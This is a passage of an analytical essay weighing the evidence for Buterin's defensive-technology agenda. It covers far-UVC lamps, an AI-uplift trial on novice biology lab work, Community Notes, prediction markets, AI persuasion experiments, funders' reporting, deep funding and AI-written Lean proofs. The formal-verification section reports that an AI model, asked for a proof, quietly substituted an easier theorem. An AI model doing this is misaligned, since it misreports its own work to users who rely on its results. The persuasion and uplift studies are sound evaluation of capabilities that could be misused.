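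The Danish result is hard to believe. The home with 30 lamps had an 88% drop, while the home with 96 had a much smaller and uncertain one, the reverse of what one would expect if the lamps were responsible. The home with 30 lamps also had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, which few of the others did. The outcome included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. With one home per arm, nobody can separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. UV Medico, which makes the lamps, is among the authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and want a randomized trial.

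They also explain that people keep trying because laboratory work suggests that far-UVC at about the strength they used can be equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour, many times what any quiet filter can provide. Better evidence should come from France, where the trial in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* put 848 ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes. Some units contain a hidden filter that blocks the light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work, and the homes swapped groups for a second winter that ended in April 2026. The French units aren't far-UVC lamps, but Veeva's registry entry *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-Term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections* describes a randomized trial of far-UVC lamps.

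Outside trials, few buildings use far-UVC. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) lists the obstacles in health care, including uncertain regulation and no standard guidelines for safety and performance. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that no regulator oversees the lamps, so anyone may sell one. It also argues that no company wants to pay for the expensive trials that would persuade a cautious hospital, because its competitors would benefit too. This is an example of Nielsen's question about who pays. Buyers can't rely on labels either. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, tested 13 germicidal ultraviolet products of several types and found that manufacturers' claims were often untestable or contradictory, or used the wrong units.

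Recognition has grown, at least among researchers, but adoption is thin and the better trials haven't shown a clear effect on infection. A blinded trial whose confidence interval for relative infection risk fell entirely below 1 would reverse the judgment about infection. The effect would also have to be large to matter in a pandemic. If each infection causes 1.8 new ones, clean air alone would have to prevent at least 44% of transmission to end the outbreak, and no randomized trial so far has shown an effect close to that.

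### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Vaccines and filters shift the balance toward defense only if attackers gain less over the same period. AI models now beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so many people worry that a beginner with a chatbot could do what used to take years of training. But these tests don't measure whether a beginner can carry out the lab work.

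In the largest public experiment on the question, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent adjudicators judged the results. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

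If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about four people and five people. By a standard calculation, numbers this small are consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The researchers therefore also pooled the results of individual tasks, which far more people completed, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or much more likely.

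A modest gain on each step could matter a great deal over a long project. If a novice has a 40% chance at each of three steps, she finishes the project about 6% of the time. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 nearly triples that, to about 18%. The completion figures don't suggest an increase that large and are barely consistent with one. If the 1.4-fold gain is real, AI probably helped more with the easier steps than with the ones where people got stuck.

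The trial is good news for defenders, at least as of mid-2025. Models with expert-level benchmark scores made no detectable difference to whether beginners could do the work, and anyone who treats those scores as a direct measure of danger has to explain why. The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, and how much weaker depends on why the AI didn't help. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, which nobody learns from text, a better chatbot will also help only a little and the result should hold for some time. If they failed because they asked the wrong questions or couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, a model that asks questions back and catches mistakes could remove the obstacle suddenly. The completion figures don't show which explanation is right.

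This kind of evidence also lags behind the technology, because it takes months to recruit people, run a laboratory and analyze the results. The companies had released newer models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. The trial also provides no direct evidence about people with some training. A graduate student who has the manual skills and lacks only specialist knowledge might gain more from AI than a beginner.

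So the evidence had established neither that AI helps novices with the whole sequence nor that it is harmless. Repeating the experiment with current models could settle much of this. An interval entirely above 1 would mean that offense had advanced, and would make the slow progress on vaccines and air look considerably worse. A narrow interval around 1 would support the view that hands-on skill is the real barrier.

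### How Community Notes picks a note

Community Notes has had much more real-world use than the biological projects. At first X, then called Twitter, showed a volunteer's note if most of the other volunteers who rated it found it helpful. In March 2022 it switched to what researchers call a bridging algorithm, which the company said required approval from "enough people from different points of view".

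The algorithm never asks anyone about their politics. It works out viewpoints from how people have rated notes in the past. The core of the code that X has published estimates each rating with this formula:

rating ≈ μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating across the site, i(rater) is how generously a person rates in general, and the two f terms represent viewpoint. A rater tends to like a note whose f value has the same sign as hers, because it suits her side, and to dislike one with the opposite sign. The last term, i(note), is the approval that remains after accounting for viewpoint and generosity. X shows the note if i(note) is high enough, at least 0.40 in the standard version.

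Suppose 70 raters lean left and 30 lean right. Note A is rated helpful by 95% of the left-leaning raters and 15% of the right-leaning ones, and note B by 70% and 65%. Under majority rule, A wins with 71 votes to about 68 or 69. Now suppose left-leaning raters have an f of 1, right-leaning raters have an f of −1, all raters are equally generous, and the site average is 0.2. Note A's approval averages 0.55 across the two sides, which leaves a remainder of 0.35 after subtracting the site average, and X doesn't show the note. Note B averages 0.675, which leaves 0.475, and X shows it. The left's larger number of raters no longer matters. The real procedure also penalizes large remainders, so a note needs a fair number of ratings before X shows it.

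In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied how the switch affected raters' behavior and concluded that polarization fell. X had told raters about the new rule in a banner on the rating screen, so they may have rated differently because they knew that pleasing one side was no longer enough. For Buterin that would be a good result, because it would mean the rule can change people's habits. But X announced the rule along with an expansion of the program, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from the algorithm.

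### Too late for most of the spread

Cross-party agreement is a demanding standard that delays notes and reduces the number published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that X had left more than 90% of volunteers' notes unpublished. Some of those notes were surely bad, but others were probably accurate and covered subjects where the two sides won't agree about anything, and where false claims often do the most damage.

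In a 2025 PNAS article, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that got notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post. The ratio suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposting had happened before the note appeared. If notes appeared when only half of it had happened, the lifetime reduction would nearly double to 23%, with no improvement in the notes themselves.

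The total effect is smaller because not every misleading post gets a published note. If one in ten did, and all misleading posts spread about equally, notes would remove about 1% of all reposts of misleading posts. Nobody has a full list of misleading posts, so the true share with notes is unknown, but it would have to be very high for the total effect to be large.

*Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how the system depends on professional fact-checkers in different languages, argues that a bridging algorithm can correct for bias among the notes people write, but not for posts that get no notes. The paper also cites emerging evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains.

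Both points bear on Meta's decision to copy the system for Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg announced it in January 2025, two days after Buterin's review, and ended the company's U.S. fact-checking partnerships at the same time. Like X's program, Meta's uses a bridging algorithm. Its adoption is strong evidence that large companies find the method attractive, although Meta may also have liked that volunteers work for free. If volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers' articles as sources, a company that stops paying for those articles weakens its own notes.

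To speed up its notes, X has let outside developers submit ones written by AI programs since July 2025, while human volunteers still decide which appear. AI can write a note within seconds, which should help with posts that nobody had written notes for. The slow part, however, is waiting for people who disagree with each other to rate the same note. If AI programs produce far more notes than volunteers can read, each note may wait longer. Letting AI rate the notes as well would remove the wait, but also the evidence that real people from both sides agreed.

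Community Notes has the best evidence of anything on Buterin's list. It has clearly been adopted, and people share a false post less once it carries a note. But nobody has shown that X users end up believing fewer false things. The favorable part of this judgment would be wrong if a study found that people who skip a noted post share the same claim from another one. The case for Community Notes would be stronger if X got most notes up before most of the sharing happened, even as AI increases the number of posts that need them.

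### Prediction markets

A prediction market contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Buterin's "breakout year" was 2024, when traders put billions of dollars into the American presidential election on Polymarket. Adoption has grown much further since.

Someone who wants to mislead the public can buy contracts to push the price up. If the true chance is 50% and he pushes the price to 65 cents, everyone who sells to him expects to gain 15 cents a contract, which gives traders a reason to correct the price. But the correction needs sellers with enough money and confidence, and small markets may have neither. In October 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several accounts, and many observers suspected an attempt to make Trump look stronger than he was. The trader turned out to believe his forecast,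 and he won a fortune. At the time, though, people couldn't tell from the price alone whether it reflected information or propaganda.

A manipulator can also attack the way a market decides which bets won. In March 2025 Ukraine and the United States had not signed a minerals deal, but Polymarket settled a contract on it as if they had, after a large holder of the token used to vote on disputes voted for that outcome. More traders wouldn't have fixed this, because the weakness was concentrated voting power, which d/acc aims to prevent.

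Insider trading is an unusual problem because it makes prices more accurate. In January 2026, a new Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro shortly before American forces captured him. If the trader knew about the raid, the bet publicly revealed secret military information that Maduro's guards could have seen. In Buterin's story of 2042, people learn of a new virus from the markets, and a leak from a laboratory insider would be welcome. More accurate prices help anyone watching them, attacker or defender, and a person who can cause an event may also bet on it first.

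People use prediction markets, but there is no evidence that the markets have improved defense. Testing this would require comparing market prices with the forecasts officials already get from experts, over many outbreaks or attacks. If the markets gave earlier or more accurate warnings and somebody acted on them, they would deserve their place on the list.

### Persuasion in private

Community Notes lets volunteers correct public posts, and prediction markets let traders bet on clearly stated public questions. AI may do much of its persuading in private conversations, where volunteers have no post to correct.

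In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI is. People discussed a policy question by text with either an AI or a human, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved compared with a control group. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the top performers from a tournament among such workers, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

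The debaters got a fair chance. They voted on which positions to argue, and the other human persuaders had to argue the same ones. They spent an average of eight hours researching the issues, at £30 an hour, and earned a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation on top of a prize pool. They were persuasive, moving opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the control group. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did (interval 3.1 to 6.1), an effect more than 50% larger.

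Typed conversation suits an AI, which can supply facts faster than any person can, and earlier work had found that fact-dense conversations are good at shifting policy opinions. A skilled canvasser might do better on the doorstep than at a keyboard. People in an experiment have also agreed to talk, while a propagandist first has to get someone to reply. Some of those 12.9 points may reflect good arguments that people had never heard rather than deception, and an honest campaign or a public health agency could use the same skill.

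Still, the capability measured in these experiments grew quickly, and neither Community Notes nor prediction markets address it. A note appears under a public post after volunteers have had time to agree on it, but a scammer's chatbot talks to people privately, one at a time, so volunteers have nothing to check. Buterin's claim that Community Notes was doing well can be true even if info defense as a whole falls behind offense.

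The experiments measure what AI can do when someone sets it up to persuade, not how many people it has misled or robbed outside the laboratory. Evidence that a real campaign had changed votes or emptied bank accounts on a large scale would show that people have used this capability to do harm. A useful experiment on defense would repeat the design with a second AI on the listener's own device, checking claims during the conversation. If that removed most of the 4.6-point advantage without stopping people from learning true things, info defense would have a method for private conversations as well as public ones.

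## What funders have reported

Since 2023, funders of early research on defensive technologies such as vaccines and far-ultraviolet lamps have mostly reported sums spent, sums raised and projects begun. Their accounts should be among the best evidence on whether d/acc is working, because funders see the failures as well as the projects that reach the newspapers.

### Entrepreneurs First

In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Matt Clifford (2024) wrote that people can either ban or regulate a dangerous technology or build better defenses against it. He thought better defensive technology was "close to a free lunch". Clifford cofounded Entrepreneurs First, the incubator behind the def/acc program, and had just returned there after leading negotiations for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

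Clifford planned a small London cohort for September 2024, which he would run himself. Each company the incubator backed would get $125,000 for 8% of its shares and another $125,000 that would turn into shares later. Microsoft offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits. Clifford listed questions for founders to work on, such as what tools governments would need against terrorists with much stronger cyber capabilities, but he did not set a target for any of the questions.

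On his website, Clifford now mentions the program in one sentence, as something he ran in 2024. He lists companies the incubator has funded but doesn't say which came from the def/acc cohort. If Entrepreneurs First has reviewed how those companies did, the review isn't easy to find. An outsider can't tell how many companies the program started, how many survive, or whether their products have protected anyone.

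The incubator does report on its companies in general, in investors' terms. In a 2025 list for investors, Entrepreneurs First included HelmGuard AI, a security company with pilots at financial firms and four late-stage deals worth over $100,000. Parakeet Security, which protects voice AI systems, had six pilots and $250,000 in possible deals. The incubator did not label either company def/acc in the list. Pilots show that customers are interested, but not that a product has stopped an attack. The best evidence on the list concerns Mutable Tactics, a robotics firm that beat 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. Unlike the sales figures, this result comes from outside judges who compared the firm with rivals. But Mutable Tactics is a military company, the kind Buterin is wary of.

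Entrepreneurs First's *2025-Q4 Portfolio News* (2025) mostly lists fundraising rounds, the biggest for a company that monitors the brain and one that answers customer calls. The incubator said its companies were worth over $16 billion, up from $3 billion in 2021, in a March 2026 press release carried by Business Standard, *Entrepreneurs First Raises $200M to Back Next Generation of Global Founders*. A company's valuation depends on the profit investors expect. If Nielsen is right that safety mostly benefits people who never bought it, valuations will understate the value of the defenses that help the most people.

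In *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, Chris_Leong expected the program to produce a wide variety of startups, including some that make autonomous weapons or diagnostic software, which may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Clifford never promised that every company would reduce that risk, but even a full count of def/acc companies would need sorting before it could serve as evidence about the largest risks.

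The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has its own incubator, which it has described through founders' accounts. In its guidebook, NCSC (2024) quoted Chris, from the security company Intruder, who said the money let him hire a chief technology officer and turn a consultancy into a product business. He probably knows what helped him, but founders whose companies folded are much less likely to appear in a guidebook.

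### Philanthropies and governments

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, started funding biosecurity five years before Covid. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes its grantees' work, such as developing affordable respiratory protection. Readers can't infer from a grantee's work on a mask how many hospitals have stocked it.

Good Ventures supplies much of Coefficient's money. In early 2025, its list *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* included $450,000 for the Pandemic Center at Brown University, $264,000 for the MIT Media Lab, and $2.17 million for Global Shield, which advocates for policy on global catastrophes. Good Ventures classifies the Global Shield grant mainly as AI risk, so anyone who added the biosecurity and AI totals would count it twice. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)* records $165,000 for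 an event about far-UVC lamps. Even if the event went very well, several more things would have to happen before it prevented an infection.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money, lists its recommended grants by recipient, sum and purpose. In one round it listed about $15 million under AI and $0.6 million under biosecurity. The largest recipients include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which got $1.6 million for "general support". Unrestricted money lets a good organization change its plans quickly, but because the funder names no specific purpose, nobody can check afterwards whether the grant achieved it.

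ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose first chair was Clifford, has £1.4 billion for high-risk research. PLOS, a scientific publisher, has covered an ARIA program for drugs that would give lasting protection through the innate immune system, the body's general defense against infection. Such a drug might work against many viruses, while PopVax's vaccine is specific to the Covid virus and its relatives. The only public facts about the program are its aim and its collaboration with Imperial College London, as one would expect of research at this stage.

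Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, offers a better model of reporting, though his small grants cover far more than defense. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he asked grantees what had happened since they were funded. One team said it had made a statistical method for complex clinical trials about ten million times as efficient to compute, and had shown it to American and European drug regulators. Then GPT-4 came out and the team dropped the work for AI safety research. Nobody audited the team's account, but it records a change of direction that a table of grants would miss, since the table would still show money for clinical trials.

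### From a joke cryptocurrency to 14 volunteers

Some of the money from Buterin's gift to the Covid relief group in India can be traced quite far. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports that the gift of Shiba Inu was worth $1 billion. The group assigned $100 million, and later another $90 million, to Covid projects of Buterin's choosing. PopVax lists a combined $20 million from Balvi and the Gates Foundation for its first vaccine.

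| Step | What is public |
|---|---|
| Gift | $1 billion on paper, about $470 million in cash |
| Money for projects that Buterin chose | $190 million |
| Grant to PopVax | At most $20 million, since Gates paid part |
| Manufacturing | PopVax made the vaccine itself |
| Safety trial | 14 of 36 volunteers dosed by October 6, 2026 |
| Open design | A promise to publish after the safety trial |
| Trial of protection | Not begun |
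| Batch from a second manufacturer | None |
| Use by the public | None |

The published evidence on PopVax's vaccine ends partway through the safety trial. The gift cited above is at least 50 times the size of the grant that produced it, so quoting only the gift would greatly exaggerate the effort behind the vaccine. When PopVax announced a production milestone in March 2026, Buterin said the d/acc roadmap was shipping, according to Live Bitcoin News. Manufacturing a novel vaccine is hard and the company deserved praise for it, but the vaccine is available only in trials.

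PopVax started in late 2021 and took nearly five years to reach its first volunteers. It spent part of that time building a factory and developing a design method that it can reuse, so the next vaccine should come faster. But five years is the entire length of the short AI timelines that worry Buterin's critics.

PopVax also accounts for only about a tenth of the $190 million. In his 2025 review, Buterin wrote that several Balvi grantees were building successful businesses on open source, but he gave no figures for the rest. Readers hear about PopVax because it got this far, and a fund could point to a vaccine like this one whether 1 in 10 or 9 in 10 of its projects had succeeded.

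### Why funders count money

The def/acc cohort is two years old. If a vaccine company needs five years to reach a first trial, it would be unfair to expect it to have prevented infections by now, so the lack of outcomes is only weak evidence that the program failed. Funders report money and headcount because those can be counted from the first day.

The funders are also assessing their own work. Clifford chose the companies and advised them, and his incubator has to persuade investors to put in more money. Buterin picked the projects that Balvi supports and then presented one of them as proof of his philosophy. This can distort the record even when funders are honest, because they hear more from grantees who are doing well and have a reason to write about those grantees.

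Even an honest count of successes doesn't show what difference the funding made. Intruder might have found another investor, and SK bioscience got a broad coronavirus vaccine into human trials without d/acc. Measuring a funder's effect would require knowing what happened to similar applicants who got no funding, and funders rarely ask about them.

Success against the worst dangers is hard to measure because it means that nothing happens. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% a year, and a program cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of five years without one is about 97.5% with the program and 95.1% without it. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the program works or does nothing should, after five such years, raise their estimate that it works from 50% to only 50.6%. A funder of pandemic defense could do everything right for decades and still have almost no statistical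 proof. For common harms such as fraud or stolen cryptocurrency, a year or two of data would be informative.

### Paying for the right to decide later

A funder can reply that early grants produce information, and that people should judge them by how much they improve later decisions. Economists call this option value. Suppose fitting lamps in a country's hospitals would cost $100 million and bring $300 million in benefits if the lamps work and nothing if they don't. If the chance that they work is 20%, buying them now loses $40 million on average. A $2 million study that settled the question would let the country buy the lamps only if they work. The average gain would be 20% of $200 million, minus the $2 million for the study, or $38 million. The study would be a good use of money even though it would have an 80% chance of finding that the lamps don't work.

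Longview Philanthropy has applied this reasoning to research on whether far-ultraviolet light irritates the eyes. The answer would show which uses make sense, and therefore which grants to make and how much to spend on the field. On the grant site Manifund, an applicant who wanted to test whether commercial scrubbers could remove the ozone created by far-ultraviolet lamps argued that "all of the possible outcomes will represent progress".

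The argument is sound, and it explains why a good portfolio can be full of dead ends. But a funder can use it to defend any grant, whatever the result. In the example, the study is worth $38 million only if somebody acts on the result. If the hospitals would never have bought lamps, or had already ordered them, the study cost $2 million and was worth nothing. So the test of a study's option value is whether its findings changed anyone's next decision. Funders could easily publish a list of the grants they made, enlarged or canceled because of an earlier result.

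### Buterin's complaint about his own field

Buterin wants more donations for open projects, but he accepts much of the criticism of how donors choose them. He thinks the selection process lacks rigor, rewards what sounds good, and favors insiders skilled at social maneuvering.

He helped design one of the systems he criticizes. Gitcoin Grants uses quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the sum:

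total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, and the shared pot supplies $9,900 of it. If one person gives $100, the total is $100 and the pot adds nothing. When the pot is too small, every project's match shrinks in proportion. The formula favors projects with many supporters over those with rich ones, as Buterin intended. But a project that doubles its small donors from 100 to 200 gets about four times the match, so its leaders have good reason to campaign. *The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025) calls the result "beauty contests". Applications that people see every day do well, while a small piece of software that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing.

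Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried having a small group of expert badge holders decide which projects to reward for work already done. Buterin found that this reduced the popularity problem but made it more useful to know a badge holder personally.

His remedy is deep funding. He starts from a famous study in which people said they would pay about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. He concludes that jurors should compare projects rather than say what each is worth to humanity. Each juror sees two projects and answers which contributed more to some third thing, and by how much. Anyone can then submit an AI model that fills in the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the money is divided according to the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

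In the usual version, each project has a score s, and its share of the money is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ for all projects. If a juror says that B is worth four times as much as A, B's score should be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, so that B gets 80% of the money that goes to the two projects and A gets 20%. A model that scores them equally is wrong by 1.39, and the procedure minimizes the sum of the squares of these errors. The jury doesn't have to compare every pair, because two answers can imply a third. If C is worth twice as much as D, and D three times as much as E, then C should be worth six times as much as E.

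### What the trials showed

Buterin paid for the first trial, with a pool of about $200,000. The organizers had planned to announce results in February 2025, but the contest closed on June 30, according to Gasquez's *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. The data released for the contest covered 40,000 pieces of software that Ethereum depends on. Gasquez writes that the part he entered asked for the relative contribution of only 45 core projects.

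In that trial, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Their answers agreed 89% of the time when the two projects were very different and 63% when they were similar. Guessing would give at least 50% agreement. Thinking longer didn't improve the decisions, although Buterin had seen the time jurors could take as an advantage. These results are encouraging for a first try, but funders usually have to choose between similar projects, such as two vaccine designs, and for those the jurors didn't agree much more often than they would have by guessing.

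Jurors seem to have agreed much less on how much better one project was. One contestant's model in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* fitted the jurors' answers with a mean squared error of 4.22. If the errors are in natural logarithms, as the method implies, the typical answer differed from the best fit by a factor of nearly eight. The same model gave 43% of the weight to three well-known projects: Ethereum's library of improvement proposals, its leading node software and its main programming language. These projects may well deserve that share, but the method was supposed to find obscure projects, and a contest among 45 core ones can't show whether it does. *Deep Funding*, a set of notes on the method, confirms that the chain of dependencies, the part that would reach obscure software, hadn't been needed so far because jurors compared every project for its effect on Ethereum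 as a whole.

The second round was part of GG24, a Gitcoin grants round. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organizers carried over 44 projects without checks, gathered 201 new ones, and let a model make most of the eligibility decisions. Using a model gives insiders less power over which projects get in, although experts had added some of the candidates by hand. The organizers also extended the questions to dependencies.

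The jury was the weak point. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found the jurors' signal sparser and weaker than before, with 98 projects to score and 4,753 possible pairs. Another contestant there did best by staying close to the organizers' starting weights. He also warned against relying on measures of popularity. This counts slightly in deep funding's favor, because it suggests the jury wasn't just rewarding fame.

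*Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the organizer who collected the jurors' answers, is the closest thing to a retrospective in this field. It describes how jurors behaved and the incentive problems the organizers ran into. The organizer also built an AI system that suggested weights to jurors. This probably made voting easier, but it weakens the design, because the jurors are there to check the AI models and can't do that well if an AI has already suggested how to vote.

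*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, proposes turning the method into a prediction market, where traders and bots bet on what a jury would decide about each project. The market could price many projects from a few verdicts. It would also make bribing the jury more tempting, because people would have money at stake in its decisions.

Nobody has yet shown that deep funding picks better projects than an ordinary committee. The trials measure agreement with jurors, who can be wrong. All the projects so far have also been software for one blockchain, and choosing among vaccines is a very different task.

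### What would persuade a skeptic

*Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* proposes running several funding rules side by side, with a simple expert rule or a random one as a control. This would work for grants too. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander reported 654 applications and 42 grants, and told the rejected applicants that many had great ideas he couldn't fund for contingent reasons. A funder with that many good candidates could take 80 borderline ones, draw lots for 40 grants, and ask all 80 three years later whether anyone was using what they had built. If half of the funded applicants and a quarter of the others said yes, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is decent evidence that the grants mattered. A gap between 35% and 25% would be too small to detect with 80 applicants.

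Funders too small to run a lottery could write down what they expect from each grant, and by when, at the time they make it. They could later pay an outsider to check every grant, including the failures. For Balvi, this would mean listing every grantee and the furthest step each had reached.

A skeptic of d/acc would also want to know whether defenders are gaining on attackers. An incubator could test this by hiring professional hackers every year to attack systems with and without its companies' products, using the best AI tools available that year. If they got into 30% of unprotected systems and 10% of protected ones in the first year, and 60% and 20% two years later, the products would still stop two thirds of the break-ins, but protected systems would be broken into twice as often.

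## Buterin's 2026 case that AI will favor cyber defense

Buterin has predicted that defenders will come out ahead of attackers in computer security. His essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published on May 18, 2026, was written for people who feared that AI would make secure software impossible. AI models had become good at finding flaws in programs, and some programmers concluded that defenders now have to spend more on AI than attackers. Others wanted to stop publishing source code. If these programmers are right, only large organizations can afford to be safe, and d/acc fails in computer security, the field its founder knows best.

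Buterin agreed that the danger was severe but thought it was limited to a transition period in which attackers have new AI tools and most defenders haven't caught up. He expects defenders to be better off afterward than they were before AI. He noted that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reached a similar conclusion about its own code without mentioning formal verification. Buterin thinks safer programming languages, better tests and sandboxes all contribute, and that AI-written proofs speed up a decades-old trend.

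### A transfer that can't create money

A tester runs a program on some inputs and looks at the results. Someone who formally verifies a program proves a statement about every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Suppose a bank moves money between accounts with this program:

```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    if balance[from] < amount, stop
    balance[from] = balance[from] - amount
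    balance[to]   = balance[to] + amount
```

The bank wants to prove that a transfer never changes the sum of all balances. The proof has three cases. If the sender has too little money, the program stops and nothing changes. If the sender and receiver are different people, the sender's balance falls by the amount and the receiver's rises by it, so the sum stays the same. If a customer sends money to herself, the program lowers her balance and then raises it by the same amount.

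A programmer can easily get the last case wrong, where an account sends money to itself. Suppose someone speeds up the program by reading both balances at the start and writing both results at the end. Alice has 70 and sends 20 to herself. The program calculates 50 for the sender and 90 for the receiver, then writes both numbers to her account, 90 last, so she ends up with 20 too much. In 2020 a thief used a flaw of this kind to take about $8 million from bZx, a cryptocurrency lending service. Ordinary testing can miss it. If the bank has a million accounts and a tester tries 10,000 random transfers, the chance that any of them goes from an account to itself is only about 1%.

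In Lean, the proof language Buterin uses, the programmer states the property as a theorem and supplies a proof. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from what came before. It would reject a proof that skipped the case of Alice paying herself, and any proof about the faster program, because there the theorem is false. Buterin uses such proofs to answer people who think security depends on which side spends more. Once Lean accepts a proof about the original program, no input to this function can create money, so an attacker can't find one however much he spends on AI.

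### Why AI makes proofs cheaper

Machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but few programmers wrote them because the work was slow and obscure. A Lean proof often has to include reasons that a person would skip, including the exact names of little-known rules. AI models can supply these quickly, and their mistakes do little damage because Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, whereas an error in an AI-written program may go unnoticed for years. A user can therefore leave a model working unsupervised for hours.

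The user still has to read the theorem at the end. Buterin once asked Leanstral, an open-weight model that specializes in Lean, to prove a statement, and it substituted an easier one. Lean can't catch this, since a proof of the wrong theorem can still be valid.

Leanstral is also relevant to the other half of d/acc, spreading power. Buterin runs it on his own laptop, at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second, so he can write proofs without depending on an AI company. Checking a proof requires even less trust, because a bank's customer can run it through Lean herself without trusting the bank, its programmers or their AI.

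He also expects proofs to make software faster. Programmers normally write in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions, usually with some loss of speed. Buterin wants AI to write the fast instructions directly and prove that they always give the same result as a slow, readable version. Yoichi Hirai, an engineer who uses this approach on Ethereum, calls it the final form of software development.

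### What people have verified, and at what cost

The best evidence on how much labor AI saves in verification comes from Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, whose work Lean (2026) summarizes in slides. Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial programs on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same piece of data in conflicting ways. The proofs were 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days with AI. An expert estimated that they would have taken five to six months without it, which implies that AI made the work roughly four to five times as fast, but nobody did the work both ways to compare. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, while Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, including one for reasoning about programs that call each other, which took two days.

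Verifying small programs with AI now takes less human help. In *Part 1 of an explainer series on formally verifying DeFi in Lean*, a developer who verified a simple token, much like the bank above, reports that AI completed the proofs, although six months earlier the same setup had needed manual help. When the series moves on to a vault that pools people's deposits, the proof fails and exposes the design flaw behind a known theft, in which an attacker distorts the value of a share by donating money to the vault.

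*evm-smith* describes a contract that holds ether, Ethereum's currency, and issues tokens against it. An AI wrote the contract in 86 bytes of raw machine code and proved that it always holds enough ether to pay everyone, even if another program interrupts it during a payment. The project's code page, *EVM-Smith*, warns against using it on a live blockchain because it is experimental and unaudited.

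Buterin's most ambitious example was a verified version of the entire Ethereum virtual machine, the program that runs every contract on the network, written directly in machine instructions. A notice on the page of the project, *evm.asm*, now says that its developers are reconsidering this approach because Pancake, a formally verified compiler, looks promising. Using Pancake would bring back the compiler that Buterin hoped to do without. The engineers haven't settled how to verify something that large, though this doesn't count against verification itself.

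People may not be able to read theorems as fast as AI writes them. In *The Final Form of Software Development*, a post from the security firm zkSecurity, a developer describes approving AI-written theorems and proofs by phone and producing 200 to 600 changes a day. At 600 changes in an eight-hour day, a person would have 48 seconds to read each one. The developer relies on automatic checks, and writes that a pass "usually means correct". Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, asked how anyone knows that what a machine has proved corresponds to reality. He suggested starting with programming languages that can be described in a few pages, so that more people can check the definitions against what they know.

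These reports support Buterin's claim that proofs have become much easier to produce, at least for small programs and for experts. They contain no evidence about attackers, and some of the software isn't ready for use.

### A small core and sandboxed edges

Buterin thinks AI will produce huge amounts of hasty code with more bugs than before, and that people should often accept this, because software with minor bugs is better than no software. He proposes that developers verify only a secure core, which they keep as small as possible. The core holds whatever must not fail, and everything else runs in sandboxes with only the permissions it needs. He lists operating system kernels, Ethereum, some hardware, and systems that control connected devices as future cores.

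If a criminal sends a picture that exploits a flaw in a phone's photo viewer, he might take over the phone and empty the owner's bank account. A sandbox would confine him to the photo viewer, which has no access to the bank.

The design protects less when what is valuable sits at the edge. An email program has to read email, so someone who breaks into it can read the email even if the core works perfectly. A proof also doesn't stop a customer from giving her password to a scammer. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* estimates that about 80% of a recent year's cryptocurrency losses came from causes such as stolen keys and social engineering, which proofs about a contract's code would not address. Nethermind works on formal verification, so it has little reason to exaggerate the method's limits.

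### How verified software fails

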